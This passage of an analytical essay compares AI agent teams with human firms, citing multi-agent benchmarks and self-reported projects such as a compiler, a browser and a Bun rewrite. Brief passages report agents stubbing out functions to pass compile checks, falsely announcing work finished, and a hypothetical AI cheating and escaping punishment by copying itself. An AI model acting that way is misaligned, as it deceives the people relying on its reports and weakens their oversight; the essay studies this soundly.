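A language model's weights are not a readable program, which raises the difficulty behind the earlier comparison with MRI scans. Supporters of the asymmetry view reply that people design AI systems, so they could make their internals easier to understand. But developers train today's networks rather than writing them line by line, so this advantage isn't automatic. An agent built on a network could still write a short program and let it make a particular decision, as the agents in the experiment did. Others could then check that decision without understanding the network, but the agent could act differently in anything the program didn't cover.

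Partial transparency may be enough for some agreements. Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, meaning how much each program could find out about which of eight programs it was facing, from nothing (0) to everything (1). They also varied how sure a program had to be that it was facing one it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure, no cooperation was stable at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. When they had to be only 50 per cent sure, 0.14 was enough for one kind of information and 0.07 for another. When they had to be certain, they needed full transparency. These results weaken the MRI objection, but only for a world with eight known programs, because someone facing an unfamiliar neural network would have no such list.

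AI systems may also be harder to punish than people. A person who breaks a contract can usually be found and made to pay. A program that can copy itself to other computers might cheat, disappear and return under a new name. One answer is to take a deposit before the deal begins, which the system loses if it cheats, however many copies it has. Deposits don't help when a system could gain more by cheating than it can afford to put down, as in a struggle for control of everything both sides own. The owners of an AI system can also be held responsible for it, but only if they can be identified.

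### Shared law or shared goals?

If AI systems can make binding agreements among themselves, people need to know whether those agreements will protect humans too. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among robots to moving to another country. Someone who had to emigrate would care more about whether she could earn a living there and whether the law would protect her from theft and violence than about the values of the people who lived there.

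Hanson argues that while robots are not much more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled, law-abiding partners. Once robots are far more capable, he thinks people would be like retired foreigners living on their savings. People could still live well if the law that protected their property was the same law the robots used to keep the peace among themselves, because the robots would then have their own reasons to uphold it.

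Dai answers that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need such laws, which implies that trying to preserve human legal institutions for a world of advanced AI would probably be futile. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?* replies that trade is a poor substitute for shared values, because a person would gain far more from a world economy devoted to pleasing her than from one she could only trade with. That is true if people know how to give AI systems such values, but Hanson's argument is most useful if they don't.

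Even if AI systems never merge, another reason to doubt Hanson is that powerful parties can share a law and still exclude weaker ones from it. European powers were often in conflict in the nineteenth century, but they divided most of Africa between them without a general war. The agreements that kept the peace among them gave Africans little protection.

Dai's answer depends on most powerful AI systems being free to merge. A shop's purchasing agent couldn't merge with a supplier's agent unless the shop's owner gave up control of it. Dai's point about corrigible systems suggests that many others couldn't merge for similar reasons. As long as people control most AI systems, those systems will need contracts and some way to enforce them.

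### AI help for human bargainers

People could use some of the same methods. In one proposal, each party would tell an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator that hears both sides' secrets without revealing them. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from 2024, already does a simpler kind of mediation by helping groups find statements that their members can agree on.

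Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to a mediator of this kind. In their proof, both traders report their values privately to a coordinator, who decides whether there is a sale and at what price. They show that this coordinator can reproduce the result of any other way of bargaining. Even a perfectly trustworthy AI mediator couldn't get the bicycle traders past 84 per cent if they could safely lie to it.

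An AI mediator might help two sides reach a bargain by checking their claims without revealing their secrets. Suppose a company wants to sell a factory to a rival but won't let the rival see its accounts. An AI system could read the accounts, tell the buyer only whether the company's claims about them are true, and then delete everything it had read, which a human inspector can't do. Two hostile states might similarly let a system study their war plans and announce only each side's chance of winning. Both states would have to trust the system to be neutral, and the security needed for this doesn't exist yet.

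AI arbitrators could help people enforce small agreements. A designer owed £300 won't sue if a court case would cost her £1,000, and a client who knows this may decide not to pay. If an AI arbitrator could settle the dispute for a few pounds, with the client's money held by a third party until then, she could safely take the job. AI systems are still poor at weighing conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and courts would have to accept their rulings for this to work. Companies could also use tools like these to fix prices in secret.

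Where such tools work, people will be able to make bargains they can't make today. AI systems would then have a smaller advantage over people who use AI than over people who bargain alone.

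## What do experiments with teams of AI agents show?

Researchers can test some of these arguments by giving the same job to a team of language models and to a single one. In nearly all the experiments so far, the agents share a goal and communicate in text, so the results provide little evidence about bargaining between AI systems with different goals, or about the wordless exchange that Patel and Millidge expect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* notes that its findings could change if agents shared internal states directly.

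### Two programmers who cannot see each other's work

*CooperBench* contains 652 tasks based on 12 real software projects. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and tests both features. The researchers chose features that can work together but are likely to clash, and in 77 per cent of the tasks even the reference solutions conflict. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

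The table shows how often both features worked.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across all five models, pairs completed 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. The paper gives several other figures for the loss, including 30 per cent in its summary and 41 per cent in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. Both members of each pair were copies of the same model with different contexts, and sharing the same weights was not enough to make them coordinate well.

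Letting the agents exchange messages didn't raise their success rate either. Pairs succeeded 17.1 per cent of the time on average with messages and 17.6 per cent without, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. The messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. With ordinary merging software, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. But the agents had mostly used their messages to prevent a problem that software could fix afterwards. A simple rule that kept both agents' versions of any clashing lines raised both figures to about 27 per cent.

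The agents were much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, each agent had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as different groups, and by default they were supposed to count as the same group. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent stated the correct default, the second later reported the opposite, and neither noticed the difference.

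The researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts to find out why. In 42 per cent, one agent had explained what it was doing but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents communicated badly, for instance by ignoring a direct question.

None of the limits on information explains why the pairs did worse than one agent. Messages arrived immediately, and the agents could divide the two features however they liked. One agent could have sent the other its feature description and let it write all the code, and the pair would then have succeeded about as often as a single agent. The loss of 20 percentage points with GPT-5 therefore reflects poor teamwork that better agents could avoid. A lasting limit might still restrict how much time a second agent can save, but *CooperBench* scores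 whether the code works rather than how long it takes.

Two of the researchers, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang, also think the problem can be solved. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), they and their colleagues recommend training models to coordinate, because they don't expect better prompts to be enough. Rewriting the prompts brought only marginal improvements. Some pairs already coordinated well, usually by agreeing early on exactly who would edit what. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two agents' changes clashed 29 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent otherwise. Early planning may not have caused all the difference, since agents that plan early may be better in other ways.

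The test also made teamwork harder than it usually is, because the agents couldn't see each other's code or fix the merged program. Human programmers can do both, and can merge their work early. *CooperBench* suggests that the agents' training may have been a handicap here, because models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, and the agents had to rely on such claims. The researchers contrast the agents with human teams, which they say usually get more done when they add people, but they didn't give the tasks to any human pairs.

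The two best models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures may no longer describe the best agents.

### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

In *CooperBench*, both agents had to change the same code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers a wider range of work. Its researchers, mostly at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with teams organised in four ways. In the first, three agents worked without communicating and the system simply combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator divided the work among three other agents and checked their results. In the third, three agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between workers.

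The teams had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could use less computing than the single agent. The table shows how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored than the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Workers who never communicate | Workers with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
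| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

The results for the last two rows are less certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each kind. Debating teams did best in web research and office work, with gains of 9 and 6 per cent. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was almost zero.

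Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely separate. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in the researchers' example, it never got far into any of them.

Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to craft the wall, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting needed a separate agent, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

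However good the agents are, they can't gain much by splitting up steps that have to be done in order. But this doesn't explain why the teams scored at most half as much as the single agent. A competent manager would have given the whole job to one agent and left the others idle, but no manager could do this because the researchers had fixed the form of each team in advance. The Minecraft result therefore shows how much a badly chosen organisation can hurt performance. AI systems could avoid this mistake if they were free to choose their own organisation.

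The fixed budget also limits what we can learn from the study about copying, because the agents had to share a given amount of computing. An operator with spare hardware could instead give each new copy a full budget, which would make the extra agents look better.

### Do errors spread?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose workers never communicated and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work the errors caused, based on the text the agents produced, not how many more mistakes the teams made than a single agent. The differences in failure rates were much smaller. Single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks on average, teams whose workers never communicated failed 63 per cent (1.2 times the single-agent rate), and teams with a coordinator failed 54 per cent.

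Having a coordinator check the work seemed to help, as agents were then less likely to contradict themselves or forget something they had already established. But elaborate organisation also caused coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8 per cent with a coordinator alone and 12.4 per cent when the workers also talked among themselves.

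The study also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Among teams with a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. We would expect this if copying the best worker were valuable, but it is weak evidence about coordination, since a mixed team also has less able members. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher than teams of identical models.

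### Will better models need teams less?

The study concludes that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. If so, better models might make teams less useful, whether or not coordination became easier.

The evidence for this threshold is mixed. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. But the study also included a stricter statistical test, which allows for the fact that all the results come from only six sets of tasks. That test confirmed that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. It didn't confirm that extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises, because chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about one time in ten.

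Even if the threshold is real, it needn't make teams obsolete. Success rates depend on how hard the tasks are, so a model that succeeds on more than 45 per cent of today's tasks may fall below that rate when people give it harder ones.

The researchers later tested three newer models on web research.

| Model | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
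| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

Teams still helped, and the two Gemini models gained about 40 per cent. That slightly overstates the gain, because it uses the best of four kinds of team, chosen after seeing the results. The test also showed how hard it is to predict which kind of team will work best. The study's formula had correctly predicted the best kind for 87 per cent of the cases held back from the original data. For all three new models, it wrongly predicted that a coordinator combined with discussion between workers would be best.

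### Common kinds of failure

Success rates don't show what goes wrong inside a team. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of what agents did in seven widely used systems that run several language models together, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each category, from an analysis of more than 200 records.

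| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 42% | An agent ignores part of its instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Checking the work | 21% | Nobody tests the result properly |

Only the second group necessarily involves more than one agent. A single agent can also ignore its instructions, repeat a step or stop without checking its work, so well over half of the failures in the table might have happened without a team. The shares measure how often each kind of failure occurred, not how much damage it did.

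The later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 records. Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, and some failures of that period had little to do with teamwork. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system in which one model first had to list the agents to recruit. With a small version of Qwen2.5, more than half of the failures on two sets of exam questions occurred because a model wrote something in the wrong format. A better model should make few such mistakes, and ordinary software could correct many of them.

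Cemri and colleagues nevertheless doubt that better models will be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even organisations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. The Minecraft teams are a good example of a flawed structure. But Cemri and colleagues assume that AI teams resemble human organisations, which is the point in dispute, and that agents have to accept the structure they are given. Companies are hard to reorganise because somebody usually loses a job or status. Agents that shared a goal would have no such reason to resist, though they would still have to work out which structure was better.

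Lists of failures can also leave out the successes needed for comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what went wrong in discussions that ended with an incorrect answer, and acknowledges that this omits problems in discussions that ended correctly. If agents ignored each other just as often when they succeeded, that might not be what caused the failures.

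The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied also gave their agents a common coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the earlier failures, such as those that depend on a shared conversation history, cannot occur in this setting, but new ones appear, including never finding out that another agent has an ability the job requires. This setting is closer to how agents from different companies would deal with one another, so results from teams under one operator may not apply to them.

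### Facts that only one agent knows

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups called a hidden profile, in which the best choice is clear only when the group puts its information together. Suppose three interviewers are choosing between two applicants for a job. Anna has six strengths and Ben has four. All three interviewers know about Ben's four strengths, but each knows about only two of Anna's, with no overlap. Each interviewer therefore starts out preferring Ben, by four strengths to two. If they told one another everything they knew, they would all prefer Anna.

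Groups can easily miss the best choice even when everyone is honest and wants the right answer. Suppose three interviewers are choosing between Anna and Ben. All three know Ben's four strengths, but each of Anna's six strengths is known to only one of them. If each interviewer has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a strength that all three know comes up 78 per cent of the time, while a strength that only one knows comes up 40 per cent of the time. On average, the group hears about 3.1 of Ben's strengths and 2.4 of Anna's, so it is likely to choose Ben.

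*Consilience* (2026) describes a 2012 review that combined the results of many such experiments with people. Groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups where everyone had all the facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a version of the test for language models. It has 65 tasks, some adapted from the experiments with people. All the agents receive the same general information, and each also receives one private clue. They discuss the problem before they decide, and can find the right answer only by combining their clues. According to *Consilience*, groups of language models reproduce many of the failures seen in human groups.

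HiddenBench is a good test of whether a failure comes from the agents or from a lack of communication. Each agent has only one clue, which it could share in a sentence or two, so a group of four could all have the full information after four short messages. The groups that fail can therefore communicate enough but don't do it well. More able agents, or a rule that everyone must begin by listing what they know, should prevent most of these failures.

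In larger jobs, agents could fail in the same way because each has read more than it can tell the others. HiddenBench can't test this because it gives each agent so little information to pass on.

Even information that reaches everyone can get lost in discussion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose members criticised one another's forecasts until they abandoned a minority view that had been correct. In another team, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. People make both mistakes too. Copies of one model may be especially prone to the second if they share blind spots, because a copy may not notice an error it would have made itself.

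### Adding more agents

The asymmetry view is mainly about large organisations, but most of these experiments used two to four agents. A few used more, or at least varied the number.

*CooperBench* includes a small test of 46 tasks, in which teams of two agents succeeded 69 per cent of the time, teams of three 47 per cent and teams of four 30 per cent. If each new agent also brought a new feature, the larger teams had a harder job, because more features had to work at once. Suppose each feature worked 83 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two features would both work 69 per cent of the time, three would all work 57 per cent and four 47 per cent. On that assumption, a little over half of the fall from two agents to four would come from having more features, and the rest from the agents interfering with one another's work.

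*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested teams of up to nine agents with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when they debated, and its gains shrank beyond five agents when they had a coordinator. So the better model seemed to work best in smaller teams, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ability mainly made agents better at coordinating. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the total budget was fixed, so each agent had less to work with as the team grew.

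The study also estimated how quickly the work of coordinating grows. It found that the number of turns a team takes rises roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. A team of ten would take about 157 turns, compared with seven for a single agent. The result of the worked example at the start depended heavily on an exponent of this kind.

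The figure of 1.72 is less informative than it looks, because it comes from teams of one to four agents that differed in organisation as well as size. Three agents that never communicated took 11 turns on average, while three that debated took 26. With so few team sizes, nobody can separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of organising them differently. The study infers from this figure that teams reach a hard limit beyond three or four agents, which fits poorly with its own finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

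*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that build web applications. It counted tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, which roughly measure how much computing a team uses. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more per agent.

But eight may not be the best team size. Suppose that building an application takes 64 units of work regardless of how many agents share it, and that coordination adds n² units for a team of n.

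| Agents | Total units | Units per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 8 | 128 | 16 |
| 16 | 320 | 20 |

The cost per agent is lowest with eight agents, but coordination then makes up half of the total cost, and one agent could do the job for about half as much. An operator would choose eight only if finishing sooner was worth the extra money. The real teams may not follow this formula, but they also kept using more tokens in total as they grew past the most efficient size.

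Another way to study larger groups is to let each agent talk only to a few neighbours. *AgentsNet* (2025) places language models in a network and has them solve problems about the network together. In one well-known problem, each agent has to pick a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours. In another, all the agents have to agree on a single value.

Some of the difficulty in such a test comes from the network. Suppose 16 agents are connected in a ring, and each can message only its two neighbours in each round. News from one agent takes eight rounds to reach the agent opposite, however intelligent the agents are. With 100 agents, it takes 50. If the agents could all message a central hub instead, any message would arrive in two rounds, whatever the size of the group.

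Researchers can use this minimum to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If 16 agents in a ring have only five rounds to agree on a value that depends on what each of them knows, they can't be sure of success. If they still disagree after 20 rounds, they are coordinating badly. *AgentsNet* points out that the shape and size of a network also strongly affect how well people coordinate. A group of AI agents that does worse as its network grows may therefore be no worse at coordinating than people. A fair comparison would have to give both the same network and the same number of rounds.

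## What has happened when many AI agents work together in practice?

Most experiments with AI teams use fewer than ten agents, but companies have put dozens or hundreds to work on a single project. Most accounts of these projects come from the people who ran them. They chose which projects to write about, and most were describing their own employer's products, so the accounts show what agent teams can do at their best rather than what they usually do.

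### Four large projects

The AI company Anthropic sells a research service based on its Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that a lead agent plans how to answer a question, starts several other agents to search for different parts of the answer, and combines what they find.

In the other three projects, agents wrote software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that hundreds of agents wrote a web browser for Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

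All the figures in the table are self-reported.

| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research service, 2025 | A lead agent and usually 3 to 5 others | Minutes per question | About 15 times the tokens of a chat | Asked the question and wrote the agents' general instructions |
| Compiler, February 2026 | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Designed the tests and the way agents claimed tasks |
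| Browser, early 2026 | Several hundred at peak | About a week | Trillions of tokens, price not given | Designed the team and wrote its instructions |
| Bun, May 2026 | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer planned the work, watched the agents and corrected their instructions |

The three programs work but have faults. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system, but it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces is slow. Cursor never meant outsiders to use its browser. R&D World points out that the browser was not entirely "from scratch", because it uses Mozilla's Servo engine and other existing code. The new version of Bun broke 19 things that had worked before. Sumner says his team has fixed them all.

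Outsiders have checked some of this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, was generally impressed with Carlini's compiler. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, says that the company's programming tool Claude Code already uses the Rust version of Bun. Willison (2026) found evidence of that version in his own copy of Claude Code.

### What did the extra agents add?

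Only the research service has a measured comparison with a single agent. On Anthropic's own test, the team did 90.2 per cent better. But Anthropic also found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more.

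A single agent couldn't necessarily catch up by reading four times as much, because its context would fill up. One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A team of agents succeeded by dividing up the work, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This question needs little coordination, because an agent can look up one company's directors without knowing another's. In 2025 Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for most programming, which has fewer parts that agents can do separately.

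Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it. That is roughly 6,000 working hours. If 64 agents worked day and night for 11 days, they used about 17,000 hours, nearly three times as many. The time saved therefore seems to have come mainly from running many agents at once, rather than from each agent doing more per hour than a person.

Sixty-four engineers sharing 6,000 hours of work equally would finish in about two and a half weeks. By Brooks's reasoning, they would take much longer, because they would have to learn the code and divide the job between them. The Bun project is thus a good example of agents avoiding delays that people would probably have faced. The comparison is rough, since Sumner's estimate for people is a guess and the agents spent some time waiting for a slow disk.

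### Getting in one another's way

At Cursor, Lin first tried a team of agents with equal roles. Each agent looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and updated the file. Only one agent could change the file at a time, so each had to lock it while the others waited. Some agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that 20 agents slowed to the output of one to three.

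A queue like this limits output no matter how many agents there are. If each task takes an hour, and an agent holds the lock for 24 minutes of it, the team can finish at most two and a half tasks an hour.

Carlini's team was almost as large and had no manager either, but its locks worked. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file for that task, so agents didn't have to queue for a single file. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored their code rejected the second claim, and that agent chose another task. The two projects used different models, which may explain part of the difference, but Cursor's trouble probably came mostly from the design of its lock. A group of 16 or 20 agents isn't inherently too large to work without a manager.

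Carlini's agents got stuck later, when they began compiling Linux. Until then, each had worked on a different failing test. Now they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. The job seemed impossible to divide until Carlini himself found a way, which was to compile most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files. Each agent could try a different selection and find different bugs.

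In the Bun project, agents sharing one folder began interfering with one another within about two minutes. One ran a command that put aside all unsaved changes in the folder, including other agents' work. A separate copy of the code for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, assigned 16 agents to each, and banned the commands that caused the trouble.

### Planners and workers

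Removing the locks didn't solve all of Cursor's problems. With nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. Lin therefore tried a planner that set out the work, an executor that assigned it to workers, and a judge that decided whether it was finished. The other agents then had to wait for the slowest worker, and the team couldn't easily change its plan halfway through.

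Next, Lin gave the planning to the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, assign tasks, review code and combine the results, among other duties. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was finished when it wasn't.

In the design Lin finally chose, a planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part further. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers. It then sends the planner a report that includes any problems it noticed. This structure is close to the reporting tree in the worked example.

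Lin also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and combined all the workers' changes. At its peak, the team saved about 1,000 changes an hour. An integrator that spent one minute on each could have handled only 60 an hour, so the team would have needed 17 integrators to keep up. The workers could already combine their changes themselves.

The team also worked faster when Lin stopped insisting that every change be free of errors. Under the strict rule, one typo could stop the whole project, because many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with one another's fixes. Lin says the number of errors stayed low and stable under the looser rule. He recommends that an agent regularly clean up a separate copy of the code for release.

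An agent that manages others can also delegate badly. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent sometimes started 50 agents to answer a simple question. When the lead asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one agent studied the car industry's chip shortage of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead tell each agent what to find, where to look and where its task ends. Anthropic also suggests that the lead use one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for a complex question.

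### Tests, reviewers and written records

An agent that starts a new session remembers nothing from the last one. Building the compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about nine a day for each of the 16 places on the team, as if a firm replaced its whole staff nine times a day. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project, and stuck agents often listed the approaches that had already failed.

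Sumner settled many questions in advance, which let agents working on different files make the same choices without contacting each other. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide for all the agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Automatic tests let agents check whether their work fitted with everyone else's. Bun already had a suite of more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Few projects start with such a precise description of the finished product. The browser was harder to describe precisely, and Lin found that vague instructions led agents to spend time on features that hardly anyone uses.

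An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. Sumner asked his agents to make every part of the code compile, and some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. He changed the instructions for the agents that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Two agents reviewed each change to Bun. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their only job was to find faults. While the team was fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, 16 agents wrote fixes, 32 reviewed them and 16 applied the reviewers' corrections, so half of the agents were checking other agents' work.

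### How much do these teams resemble firms?

Most of these solutions have a close equivalent in human organisations.

| Problem | AI teams | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Planners assign tasks to workers | Managers assign tasks to staff |
| Avoiding clashes | Separate copies of the code, one file for each task | Separate departments and responsibilities |
| Checking that the work fits | Automatic tests and reviewer agents | Inspections and audits |
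| Sharing decisions | Guides and progress files | Manuals and minutes |

The resemblance supports the common-limits view, because agents with the same goal, and often the same weights, still needed these arrangements. Lin suggests that his final design may be the correct way to organise software projects, since it resembles some human teams even though nobody trained the models to work that way. But the people who chose the design knew how firms work, and the models had learned from text written by people. Cursor's experience is better evidence, because it started with a team of equals and gave that up only after it had failed.

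The Bun project also casts doubt on Dai's prediction that loyal AI workers would remove the costs of monitoring and auditing. Many of the faults that Sumner's reviewers caught were honest mistakes, such as freeing the same memory twice. Some agents also behaved as if they were shirking, by avoiding hard tasks or claiming to have finished when they hadn't. They had nothing to gain from doing less work, so the cause was probably their training or instructions. Anyone who runs a team of today's models still has to guard against this behaviour.

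The teams were much easier to reorganise than firms, as the asymmetry view predicts. Lin removed the judge and the integrator without anyone losing a salary or defending a department. Sumner could correct a habit shared by dozens of agents by editing one set of instructions, whereas a manager would have to persuade or retrain dozens of people.

Lin also claims that the final design provides "linear scaling of token throughput", meaning that doubling the number of agents doubles the text they produce. If useful work grew in the same way, the exponent in the worked example would be 1 and coordination would not limit the team's size. But Lin gives no measurements for teams of different sizes, and token throughput includes text from agents that duplicate one another's work.

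Disk speed sometimes limited the agents more than coordination did. Hundreds of Cursor's agents were compiling the browser on one machine, and its disk couldn't keep up. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained parts, which greatly reduced the wait for compilation, and the team worked several times as fast. Bun's agents also had to wait for the disk, because Sumner had forgotten to raise its speed limit.

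### Thousands of agents at once

Anthropic runs far more agents than any of these projects used. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. That number alone doesn't show that the agents were working together. If 3,000 employees each ran ten agents on their own projects, the total would be 30,000, but no team would have more than ten agents.

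### Waiting for human reviewers

Agents can write code faster than people can review it. Suppose ten engineers make 50 changes a week and each change takes an hour to review. Reviewing them takes 50 of the team's 400 working hours. If AI tools let the engineers make 500 changes a week, reviewing would take 500 hours, more than the team has. Their firm could hold changes back, review them less carefully or let AI systems do the reviewing.

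*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which somebody normally reviews before it goes in. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

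The company reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month, and the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Output doubled despite the strain on human review because the company relied more on automation and less on careful reading.

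The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the number of later fixes, so the automated reviewers may have been good enough. But some damage could take longer to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. He and colleagues also warn that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. They studied developers working with AI tools rather than large teams of agents, but such teams would need even more review.

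Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the company's own account, reported in The Decoder. The article connects this with Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. If a change takes four days to write and one to review, even instant writing would make the whole process only five times as fast.

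People at Anthropic also see only a tiny part of what its agents do. An automatic system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Sumner likewise read only some of the million or so lines his agents added to Bun, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes.

Letting agents approve one another's work would remove the wait for human reviewers, but people would then have to trust code they hadn't read. This is a principal-agent problem, because the agents know much more about the code than the people who will be responsible for it. Better coordination among the agents wouldn't solve this problem, and it could make the wait for human reviewers longer by helping the agents produce more code.

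## If coordination became cheap, how large would firms and minds grow?

The agent teams at Cursor and Anthropic each worked for a single company. If such teams became easy to coordinate, a company could do far more of its work itself. But its agents might also make it easier to buy from other companies, and then it could do less of it itself.

### Make or buy

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could trade with one another instead, and answered that trading has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. They often can't say in advance what they will want, so a long-term contract has to leave the details open. An employee agrees to follow an employer's instructions within certain limits, and that one agreement replaces many separate contracts. Coase called the costs of trading "marketing costs". Economists now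 call them transaction costs, a phrase he didn't use in the article (Essential Scholars, 2023).

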